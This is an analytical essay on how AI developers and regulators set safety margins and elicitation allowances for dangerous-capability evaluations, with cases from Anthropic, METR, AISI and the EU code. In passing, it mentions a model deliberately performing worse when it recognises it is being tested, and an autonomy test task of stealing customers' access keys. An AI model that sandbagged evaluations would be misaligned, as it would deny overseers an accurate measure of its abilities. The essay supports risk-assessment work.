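Lowering a warning line reduces missed dangers and increases false alarms. The best place for the line depends on how closely the test score tracks the danger. A supervised laboratory exercise might be a close proxy for the danger, and a knowledge quiz a loose one. Suppose that 100 models take a test, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless, and that the developer can put the line at 60 points or at 40. The developer considers a missed danger ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the table counts each missed danger as 10 and each false alarm as 1.

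| | Line at 60 | Line at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Close proxy | 2 missed, 8 false alarms: cost 28 | 0 missed, 32 false alarms: cost 32 |
| Loose proxy | 8 missed, 16 false alarms: cost 96 | 1 missed, 56 false alarms: cost 66 |

The higher line is slightly better with the close proxy, but the lower line is much better with the loose one, even though it flags 56 of the 80 harmless models. If the score were unrelated to the danger, the developer would do best to treat all 100 models as dangerous, for a total loss of 80, compared with 200 for ignoring every result.

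Which line is better also depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. With either proxy, the lower line would be better if a missed danger were more than 12 times as bad, and the higher line would be better if it were less than about six times as bad. Two people may therefore agree about the test but disagree about where to put the line because they weigh the two errors differently.

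No AI developer can fill in such a table with real counts, because that would require scores from a set of models already known to be dangerous. But a developer can reduce the burden of false alarms by having the warning line trigger only a closer look, and can then set the line very low.

### Anthropic's yellow and red lines

Anthropic took this approach to biology in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, conversations with experts had shown that it was difficult to define strict pass marks with confidence. The company therefore set the bar "relatively low". A model that crossed it would prompt discussions with experts and a review of transcripts, to decide whether the risk was real or the line was too cautious. Either of two results would be enough:

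- People below expert level became more than 25% more accurate on advanced weapons-related questions with the model than with Google alone.
- The model scored 25% higher than its predecessor, Claude 2.1, on one of two sets of biology questions.

Claude 3 Opus, the model under test, did not reach either warning line. A weakness of the comparison with Claude 2.1 is that it detects how much a model has improved rather than how capable it is. If Anthropic had kept comparing each model with the one before, two successive gains of 20% would have compounded to 44% without triggering a warning.

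For cyberattacks, the warning line itself depended on expert judgment. To cross it, a model had to succeed in at least one of five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert task, and security researchers had to find that the transcripts showed expert-level intuition. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one task. The advisers were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed an attacker had already reached the difficult last step. They may well have been right. But outsiders have less to check when experts can dismiss a warning before it counts than when the warning comes first and the experts then explain why it was false.

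Anthropic's staff called the warnings yellow lines and the dangerous capabilities red lines. One employee explained that a yellow-line test should be easier to build or run than a red-line test, and that a model that fails it should also fail the red-line test. His example was an autonomy task in which the model had to register a misspelled web address. Testers could leave out that step because the supply of good misspellings is limited. Claude 3 Opus passed a simplified version of a task without that step, in which it set up a copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. But it failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks, so it stayed below the line.

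This design doesn't need a unit of capability. If the dangerous task contains every step of the easier one, a model that can't do the easier task can't do the dangerous one either. However, the design doesn't show how much warning the developer will get. If the easier task leaves out only a step as simple as registering a web address, a model might reach the yellow and red lines at almost the same time.

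Anthropic staff also guessed that three more months of better elicitation would have about a 30% chance of taking the model over the yellow line for autonomy, and the same chance of taking it over at least one of the yellow lines for weapons. A reader asked how high such a probability would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as crossed. An Anthropic employee replied that it was reasonable to continue almost regardless of the forecast, because the yellow line was already set below the red line and the 6x buffer added a further margin. He also worried that tying a pause to the forecast would distort people's estimates. That is a good reason not to use the forecast as a trigger. His argument about the two margins is weaker, because Anthropic could not measure the 6x buffer with confidence.

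### Threshold or warning?

The 50% pass mark for autonomy had two meanings, which caused a dispute in 2024. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus called it a yellow line, and Zach Stein-Perlman considered this an unannounced weakening of the policy. He accepted that the old threshold might have been too low and that the model had not reached it, but thought Anthropic should have raised it officially.

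A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* found a reading that fits both documents, in which the dangerous level was 50% on all tasks that an expert could complete in two to eight hours, and the yellow line was 50% on five particular tasks. Stein-Perlman then withdrew the charge.

On this reading, the warning line and the dangerous level were both 50%, so the only margin came from counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeded in only 7% of its attempts at every task would therefore trigger the warning about half the time. That margin could be useful if danger begins when a model succeeds in about half of its attempts.

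Another reader had asked Anthropic to reword the definition because of a deeper problem. If a policy defines an ability as a score on a test, a model counts as lacking the ability whenever its testers fail to draw it out. Keeping the threshold separate from the warning line avoids this because it allows for errors in the test.

### Lines based on older models

A developer whose models are well behind the strongest ones can base its warning line on experience with those stronger models. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such developers, uses ordinary benchmarks. The developer fills in scores below those of the best models of early 2024 for general ability, and scores well below those of human experts and of reference models for dangerous skills. A model that reaches any of these scores must take full dangerous-capability tests.

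The template leaves the scores blank but describes them as "set conservatively to err on the side of safety". For reference, human experts scored 79% on a test about laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A developer might write in 45%, reasoning that a great many people used GPT-4o without any known catastrophe, so a model that is clearly weaker on every relevant test is probably not dangerous either. Aircraft designers kept their factor of 1.5 on similar grounds. The argument fails for a specialised model, which might be weak in general but strong in biology, so the template excludes models specially trained on chemical or biological data. It also fails at the frontier, where there are no stronger models with a safe record.

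For frontier models, METR suggests publishing two kinds of score for each threshold. The early warning threshold is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. If these were 45% and 70%, the margin would be 25 points. Nobody could tell how much ability those points represent, but outsiders could see whether the developer later narrowed the gap, which they cannot do with Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far."

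Google's alert thresholds also depend on the time between full assessments, because Google wants to be warned before the next one. If it doubled that time, it would have to set the thresholds lower.

### Margins expressed as risk

A margin can also be a ratio between two levels of risk. In March 2024, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance. It proposed that companies define their safety levels by the yearly probability of a catastrophe before any safeguards, and set one threshold 100 times lower than the next.

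A survey of other industries found that the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 or more people ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. The "broadly acceptable" frequency was generally 100 times lower than the maximum. With the same ratio, a company that set the threshold for its fourth safety level at once in 10,000 years would start its third level at once in a million years.

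Probability has a true zero, so dividing it by 100 is meaningful, unlike dividing a benchmark score. An absolute limit also avoids a problem with Anthropic's tentative fourth level, which a model would reach when the risk of misuse with AI equalled the risk without it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out that the risk without AI is uncertain and may change, so a company could pick whichever estimate suited it. They cited research that estimates this risk at about one in 100 a year for a biological catastrophe. An equal risk from misuse with AI would be 100 times the most permissive limit in their survey.

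The factor-of-100 margin is less generous than it looks. The limits in the survey differ by a factor of a million, so the choice of limit matters far more than the margin. The margin is also used up if a company underestimates its risk by more than a factor of 100, which could easily happen with AI.

A hundredfold difference in risk may also correspond to a fairly small difference in ability. In the earlier example of a ten-step task that fails if any step fails, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. If risk were proportional to success at this task, improving from 60% to 95% per step would use up the whole margin. The proposal was explicitly very tentative and called for a government or industry body to develop standard thresholds.

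### The safety margin in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to keep a safety margin, but does not give its size. The code, published that July, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Its safety and security chapter covers models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs of the chapter's working groups.

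Signatories have to sort each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 (the website *AI Act Documents* has the full text) requires it to apply its criteria "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account the limitations, changes and uncertainties of:

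- the sources of the risk, for example if a model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment, for example if testers did not elicit the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example if someone gets around them or switches them off.

This list covers most of the errors that can use up a margin. It names later improvements and incomplete elicitation, and a poor proxy would count as a limitation of the assessment. It does not mention that the threshold itself might be in the wrong place. It does include the failure of safeguards, which matters once a company can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

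Past accuracy is probably the most demanding item. To account for it properly, a company would compare its earlier assessments with what people later found the models could do, and widen the margin if it had usually underestimated them. Few companies have many generations of models to compare, but even five would be better evidence than none.

The measure has no number, unit or method of calculation. This is defensible, because Anthropic had already found that it couldn't support a precise figure, and a shared figure would mean different things at companies with different tests and tiers. But "appropriate" could describe almost any margin above zero, so regulators have to judge each one separately.

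Under the code, by the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying the decision to release it. The report must detail the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company can redact it only where national security law requires. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and this requirement is a qualitative warning line.

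### How companies meet the requirement

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the code, but the margins in their public frameworks are mostly in words, not numbers. Google's April 2026 framework has a "safety buffer" of unstated size. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, centres on regular risk reports, some of them externally reviewed. According to GovAI, Anthropic recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument", at certain thresholds, that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing this itself if its competitors don't.

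METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which turns the code into a document that a company could adopt, is just as general. Its summary promises "appropriate safety margins". It is more exact about when to test: at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before new teams get access to the model, among other points.

An August 2025 draft of the same document also included a tier that a model would reach by solving, with 50% reliability, cyberattack challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A company could set a warning line at four hours. If the time horizon for such tasks doubled every four months, as it recently has for METR's general software tasks, the warning would come four months before a model reached the tier.

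The companies may still be complying with the code, which calls for details of the margin in the report to the AI Office, not in a public framework. A company may have given the regulator a figure that it has not published.

The law may even discourage companies from publishing numerical margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise of a 6x buffer than a promise of an "appropriate" margin. The same study scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that their thresholds often used words like "severe" without measurable conditions.

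The EU's regulators have more room to judge whether a margin is wide enough, and they have been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Regulators could use the same power to ask how a company chose its margin, and a small staff might learn more from the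 answer than from trying to repeat the company's tests.

### Tests that models have outgrown

The code requires a measurable tier that a model has not reached, which is hard to identify when the model passes nearly every test. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its policy. *Section 2*, from an online digest of the company's safety report, notes that the model "saturates many concrete evaluations", meaning it scores at or near the top. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but the conclusion involved judgment calls.

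Suppose a test has a maximum score of 100 and a warning line at 60. The line is useful while models score 30 or 50. Once they score 98 and the developer has decided, on other evidence, that they are not dangerous, the line at 60 produces only false alarms. Moving it up to 100 doesn't help, because a slightly better model and a much better one would both score about 100.

Anthropic has responded partly by relying less on such tests. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, "rather than rely solely on" its existing assessments. The first report covered Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 system card also included a survey about internal use of the model alongside automated tests of its AI research ability. Reports and surveys can include evidence that a score omits, but neither provides a warning line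 that a company can set in advance.

The other response is to write harder tests. These are usually closer proxies, so they should cause fewer false alarms. But they take longer to build and run, and they leave a smaller margin below the level of concern. In biology, once every new model passes a knowledge quiz, the next test may be a laboratory trial with novices. If the novices succeed only with a model that is already dangerous, the first warning will come at the level of concern.

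## Allowances for better elicitation

A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since the testers may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too early. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with more tokens.

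Since a score is only a lower bound on ability, a safety margin needs an elicitation allowance to cover performance above the score that testers may have failed to draw out or that later techniques may add. With more effort, testers can draw out more of what the model can already do, but they can't account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A developer that measures its buffer in effective compute has to express a better prompt or a new tool in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to do this. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve performance by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

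1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The third step is the hard one, because measuring the gain directly would mean training a much larger model. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. Sometimes a small model with an enhancement had beaten a large one without it, and the ratio of their training compute gives a minimum for the gain. In one experiment on maths word problems, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question and a second model picked the best. Together they outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute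 to train, so the gain was more than about 26x.

In other cases Davidson and colleagues had to assume a curve relating score to training compute. One improvement to the model that picks the answers raised a maths score by 8 points, while using about 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, 8 points is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times as much compute. The same method can give extreme estimates when there is little data. One agent scored 39 points higher on a question-answering test where ten times the compute had added 15 points, so the method gives 10^(39/15), or about 400 times. That estimate relies on two data points, and they called it very uncertain.

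Most of the enhancements in a 2023 survey were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some were worth more than 20x. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) later summarised the survey as showing a gain of approximately 5x for under 1% of the compute, which presents a minimum for most enhancements as a typical value. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gave the range as 5x to 20x. The individual estimates varied much more. A translation tool gave one model no clear gain on translation, while training GPT-3 to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900x when measured by human raters' preferences. The training had directly optimised for those preferences, and it brought no gain on many other language tests.

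The survey is a good record of what researchers knew about models up to GPT-4, but its numbers are a weak basis for an allowance today. Researchers like to publish on benchmarks where their technique does well. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer data, it was smaller. If extra training barely helps on a test, even a modest improvement will look like a very large compute-equivalent gain. A plain language model can't attempt some tasks at all, such as running code over many steps, so compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for them. These tasks include many of the ones that worry developers most.

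Davidson and colleagues' argument for a safety buffer doesn't depend on any exact figure. They wanted developers to treat a measured capability as a lower bound and to apply protective measures below the level they consider dangerous, for example by counting a task as passed at a lower success rate. Their main reason was that enhancing a model can cost far less than training one. They put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few groups could afford, but 0.001% of that, the share used by the cheapest fine-tuning in the survey, is $500. A single enhancement worth 5x would also have exceeded the 1.5x of slack that Anthropic's 6x buffer left in the worst case. They thought a developer might need less buffer if it watched how customers used the model and could cut off risky enhancements, but this only helps while the developer controls every copy.

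### Gains from post-training and better software

METR (2024) measured how much modest further work could improve a model, to inform the margin in its suggested testing protocol. Its researchers tested a series of agents on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that required searching the web. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools over many steps. All the agents in the main series were based on GPT-4, so any gain came from work done after pretraining.

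OpenAI's own post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step, from which a model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. Together, these changes raised the rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain from OpenAI's work was about as large as the gap between METR's best agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and on GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the post-training was equivalent to very roughly a tenfold increase in training compute.

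METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. METR noted that its estimates might be too high, for example because it had chosen tasks on which these agents were likely to differ. It also noted that they might be too low, because the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities and METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service.

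A small team with limited access could add little to GPT-4's capabilities. OpenAI later used a new training method and a great deal of compute to build reasoning models such as o3, which is far more capable than GPT-4o despite having almost the same pretraining loss. The size of the allowance therefore depends on who might be enhancing the model.

METR's later work suggests that elaborate software around the model makes less difference than one might expect. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's simple general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models, using Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR recalculated the time horizons many times on random samples of the results. Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither product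 was clearly better. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

This is reassuring for software tasks and these two models. The products are designed for a person to check in now and then, while METR's agents worked alone. The researcher also thought that small changes to the products, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might bring moderate gains.

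### Gains from more computation per task

Since 2025 much of the research has moved from compute-equivalent gain to a more direct measurement, in which testers let a model use more and more computation on each task and record how its score rises. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, did this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran every model on five benchmarks with the same scaffold and prompts. Each model made five independent runs at each task, once with no feedback and once being told whether its answers were right. It could keep submitting new answers until the budget ran out.

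The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget beyond the level that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
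| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets there were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An allowance therefore has to come with the token budget of the original test. An allowance of one point might be enough for a developer that tested at 7 million tokens but far too little for one that stopped at 1 million.

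Feedback also affected the gain, which on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat curve shows only that their set-up stopped helping. Another scaffold, or a different way of dividing the computation between attempts, might do better.

Cybersecurity tasks showed the most persistent gains. Ten models attempted 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two longer simulated attacks and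 again found no plateau.

AISI estimated the time horizon of the strongest models on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, at about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. This sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings. AISI had found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress at that pace. Newer models also gained more from extra computation than older ones, and the trend in time horizon over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that used the gain measured on last year's model as this year's allowance would therefore probably set it too low.

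Even within cybersecurity, the gain depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on offensive puzzles rose steadily with spending, but on defensive investigations the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls.

An attacker may also use a little computation to improve the agent itself. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36, and no outside help. The agent used an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and was tested on 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students. Its success rate rose by more than 40%, from 58% to at least 81%. The puzzles were easy and the model was far from the strongest available, so the percentage may not carry over to a frontier model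 on a hard target. The cost is more informative, since almost anyone could afford it.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer worried about that danger can't tell whether extra computation would help a model with the task a great deal, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, or hardly at all, as on HealthBench.

### Why gains may not multiply

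Multiplying the gains from three enhancements worth 9x, 20x and 26x gives 4,680x. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is much lower, because enhancements for the same task bring diminishing returns. One reason for this is that different techniques often fix the same failures. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks, and better prompts and a new tool would each fix 20 of those failures. If 15 failures are fixed by both, the two together fix 25 instead of 40.

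For example, one version of the programming system AlphaCode solved 6.7% of a set of problems. Its developers then added six enhancements one after another, and the rate went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the enhancements lowered the rate slightly when added. Together, the six improved performance about as much as a 6x increase in training compute would have.

Gains can also combine very differently across tests. Google researchers fine-tuned a model on cleaned scientific text, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. On one maths test, fine-tuning alone gave an estimated gain of 5x and the two methods together gave 6x. On a harder test, the estimates were 1,700x and 1,200,000x. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high, but even without the extreme ones, no single rule for combining gains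 fits the data.

Multiplying the separate gains can also underestimate the total. Extra computation helped newer models more than older ones, so better training and more computation appear to strengthen each other. A developer that measured each separately could miss part of their joint effect. It is safest to test the techniques together, in the combinations an attacker would plausibly use.

Growth rates have the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grows more than 10x a year from pretraining, and more than 30x with post-training enhancements included, close to Anthropic's 35x. Multiplying pretraining and post-training gains may be reasonable for average progress at the frontier, but it doesn't show how much a particular model would gain on a particular dangerous task.

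### Why the average gain is a poor guide

McFadyen and colleagues measured five gains, which average about 5 points. An allowance of 5 points would be less than half the gain on two of the benchmarks and several times the gain on the other three. Averaging over models also hides differences. The gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11, measured on only 12 tasks.

Someone who wants to misuse a model can try several techniques on the task they care about and keep the best, so the average gain matters little to them. Suppose each new technique has a 5% chance of giving a very large gain on some dangerous task. After 20 techniques, the chance that at least one has given such a gain is 64%, even though the typical technique does little. The largest gain therefore tends to grow with the number of people experimenting, and it grows fastest for a model whose weights are public.

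The largest published figures are the least reliable, so a developer can't just use the largest one. They tend to come from tests that extra training compute barely affects, or from a scoring method that favoured the technique. Gains measured on tests of the dangerous ability itself would be a better source. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary analysis motivated by work at SaferAI, tried to predict how much enhancements would add over time but concluded that the data were insufficient. It had to rely on an "average task" that it described as ill-defined, and it called for experiments on how enhancements combine and on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities.

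### Four ways to set the allowance

The simplest method is to fix the elicitation effort in advance as a share of training compute. Anthropic's 1% rule, which it dropped in 2024, did this. A bill that California's governor vetoed that year was similar, covering versions of a model fine-tuned within a set amount of compute. An outsider can check whether testers used the required compute. With a fixed limit, testers also don't have to decide whether they have drawn out an ability or trained a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a rise in performance after further training doesn't by itself show which of the two has happened.

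But a limit set as a share of training compute doesn't count the computation used to run the model, the source of many recent gains. Having a model write 100 answers and pick the best needed only about 0.05% of the training compute, but each final answer took about 200 times as much computation. The limit can also exclude methods that seem to need little compute but still exceed it. The scientific fine-tuning that produced the large maths gains took about 10% of the original training compute, ten times the limit in Anthropic's old rule.

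Another method is to match the resources of a realistic attacker. Shah and colleagues want testers to put in about as much effort as "a motivated bad actor would carry out". They concede that a model's performance can always be improved further, so how much effort is appropriate "remains an open question". Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets a usable criterion by requiring the test team to be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. Both groups can read the same published research.

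A developer with a measured curve could turn this comparison into a number. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If danger begins at 30% and an attacker can afford 50 million tokens, a developer that tests with 2 million must set its warning line at 5%, an allowance of 25 points. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points, which is about 5.4 in this example. If the price of a token halved every year, an attacker whose spending stayed constant would gain about 5.4 points a year without any new technique, and the allowance would have to grow by the same amount.

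Testing at the attacker's budget would be better than extrapolating, but it costs testers more than it costs the attacker. If every run costs $10, five runs at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for a single model, while an attacker needs only one success. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the results stop improving, and show that the results have levelled off. On cyber tasks, AISI's results are often still improving at 50 million tokens.

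Matching an attacker's elicitation effort accounts only for techniques that exist at the time of the test. Redwood Research points out that a developer probably can't assemble a team that stands in for the entire machine learning research community, which will keep improving its methods. Developers can forecast the improvements or repeat the tests as methods advance, but repeating the tests helps little if someone has already copied the weights.

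A third method therefore adds headroom for later advances. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy still used this method, but its allowance would cover only ordinary progress, not "surprising advances" in widely available techniques. If post-training enhancements provide a 3x gain each year, as Anthropic informally estimates, the headroom would be about 1.7x for a model that gets a full test every six months and 9x for a stolen model that remains useful for two years.

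Developers have to judge what counts as surprising, and they have an incentive to count a lot. Reasoning models were a large advance that an extrapolation from earlier enhancements could easily have missed. Progress may also speed up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework 25% for how it accounted for post-training enhancements. The assessors praised the framework for recognising that automated AI research could bring unanticipated gains, but wanted more detail on how it accounted for them.

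Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested using a model's results on some tasks to bound what it could do on others. Developers now train models heavily, by reinforcement learning, on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding. This training probably draws out most of what a model can do on those tasks with a similar amount of computation. Models get less practice at messier work with no clear right answer, so they may have more hidden ability there. The conservative assumption is that, with better elicitation, a model could do the messier work as well as the work it was trained on. For example, if a model reliably completes coding tasks that take a professional eight hours, but only one-hour tasks in planning laboratory work, a developer would assume that it could also handle eight-hour laboratory planning tasks.

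This method needs no forecast of particular techniques, and the allowance grows automatically as the model improves. It also fits METR's finding that better software and more tokens added little on coding tasks. However, it is hard to decide which tasks in two fields are equally difficult, since eight hours of programming and eight hours of laboratory planning may demand quite different abilities. The bound would be too low if the model were unusually strong in the dangerous field, perhaps because it had learned from a lot of specialist literature. The bound also assumes similar computation per task, so a developer would have to raise it for an attacker who uses far more. If a model performs badly because it recognises that it is being tested, no fixed allowance is sure to cover the gap between its performance and its ability, which could be any size.

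## Treating a model as dangerous when its distance from the threshold cannot be shown

A developer that can't measure how far a model is from being dangerous can still decide in advance how to treat the model. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it dropped its sixfold buffer. If staff can't show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold, the company treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

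### A default instead of a distance

With a numerical margin, a developer acts when a score comes within a set distance of the threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, it acts unless it has a good argument for carrying on as before. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when the tests are poor. Suppose the threshold is 60, the required margin is 10, and a model scores 40 on a test so unreliable that its true ability could be anywhere from 20 to 80. The developer would not have to act under the numerical margin, because the score is 20 points below the threshold, but it would under Anthropic's rule, because it can't rule out an ability of 60.

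The rule also works without a unit of capability. Staff can cite failed tasks, a missing skill or the opinion of outside experts to argue that a model is far from the threshold, without putting this evidence on one scale. But they need a standard for how strong the evidence must be. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that a model lacks an ability, so a very strict standard would class every model as dangerous, and a very loose one would class none that way.

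One way to set the standard is to ask how likely danger has to be before safeguards are worth their cost. Let *q* be the probability that the model is past the level of concern, and suppose that a missed danger is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. Applying safeguards then has an expected cost of 1 − *q*, and going without them has an expected cost of *kq*. The safeguards are worthwhile if

*q* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

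If missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act unless it can show that the probability of danger, *q*, is below about 9%. If missing it is a thousand times as bad, the cutoff is about 0.1%. Without a validated capability model, nobody has a trustworthy estimate of *q*, so developers can't use the formula to decide. The formula does imply that the standard should loosen as safeguards become more expensive, and the rule as Anthropic wrote it made no allowance for that.

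Anthropic described its own standard with terms such as "compelling case" and "strong evidence". If staff couldn't meet it and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, the company had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't find any, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards (AI Safety Level 3), the first time it had used them for a model, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed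 "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, who oversaw the policy, told TIME that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

The missing evidence was about laboratory work. Anthropic had run trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with Claude as well. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude Opus 4 and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. But a novice with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. The company's only laboratory trial, in 2024, had eight participants and used basic procedures. It found no benefit from Claude, but the participants with only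 the internet did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts thought.

The precaution placed several burdens on Anthropic. The company installed classifiers, which are AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. These used a "moderate" amount of extra computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so the company had to vet trusted customers for exemptions. One outside commenter guessed that the classifiers added about 4%, and possibly 10%, to the cost of running the model. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. In its policy, the company expected roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security.

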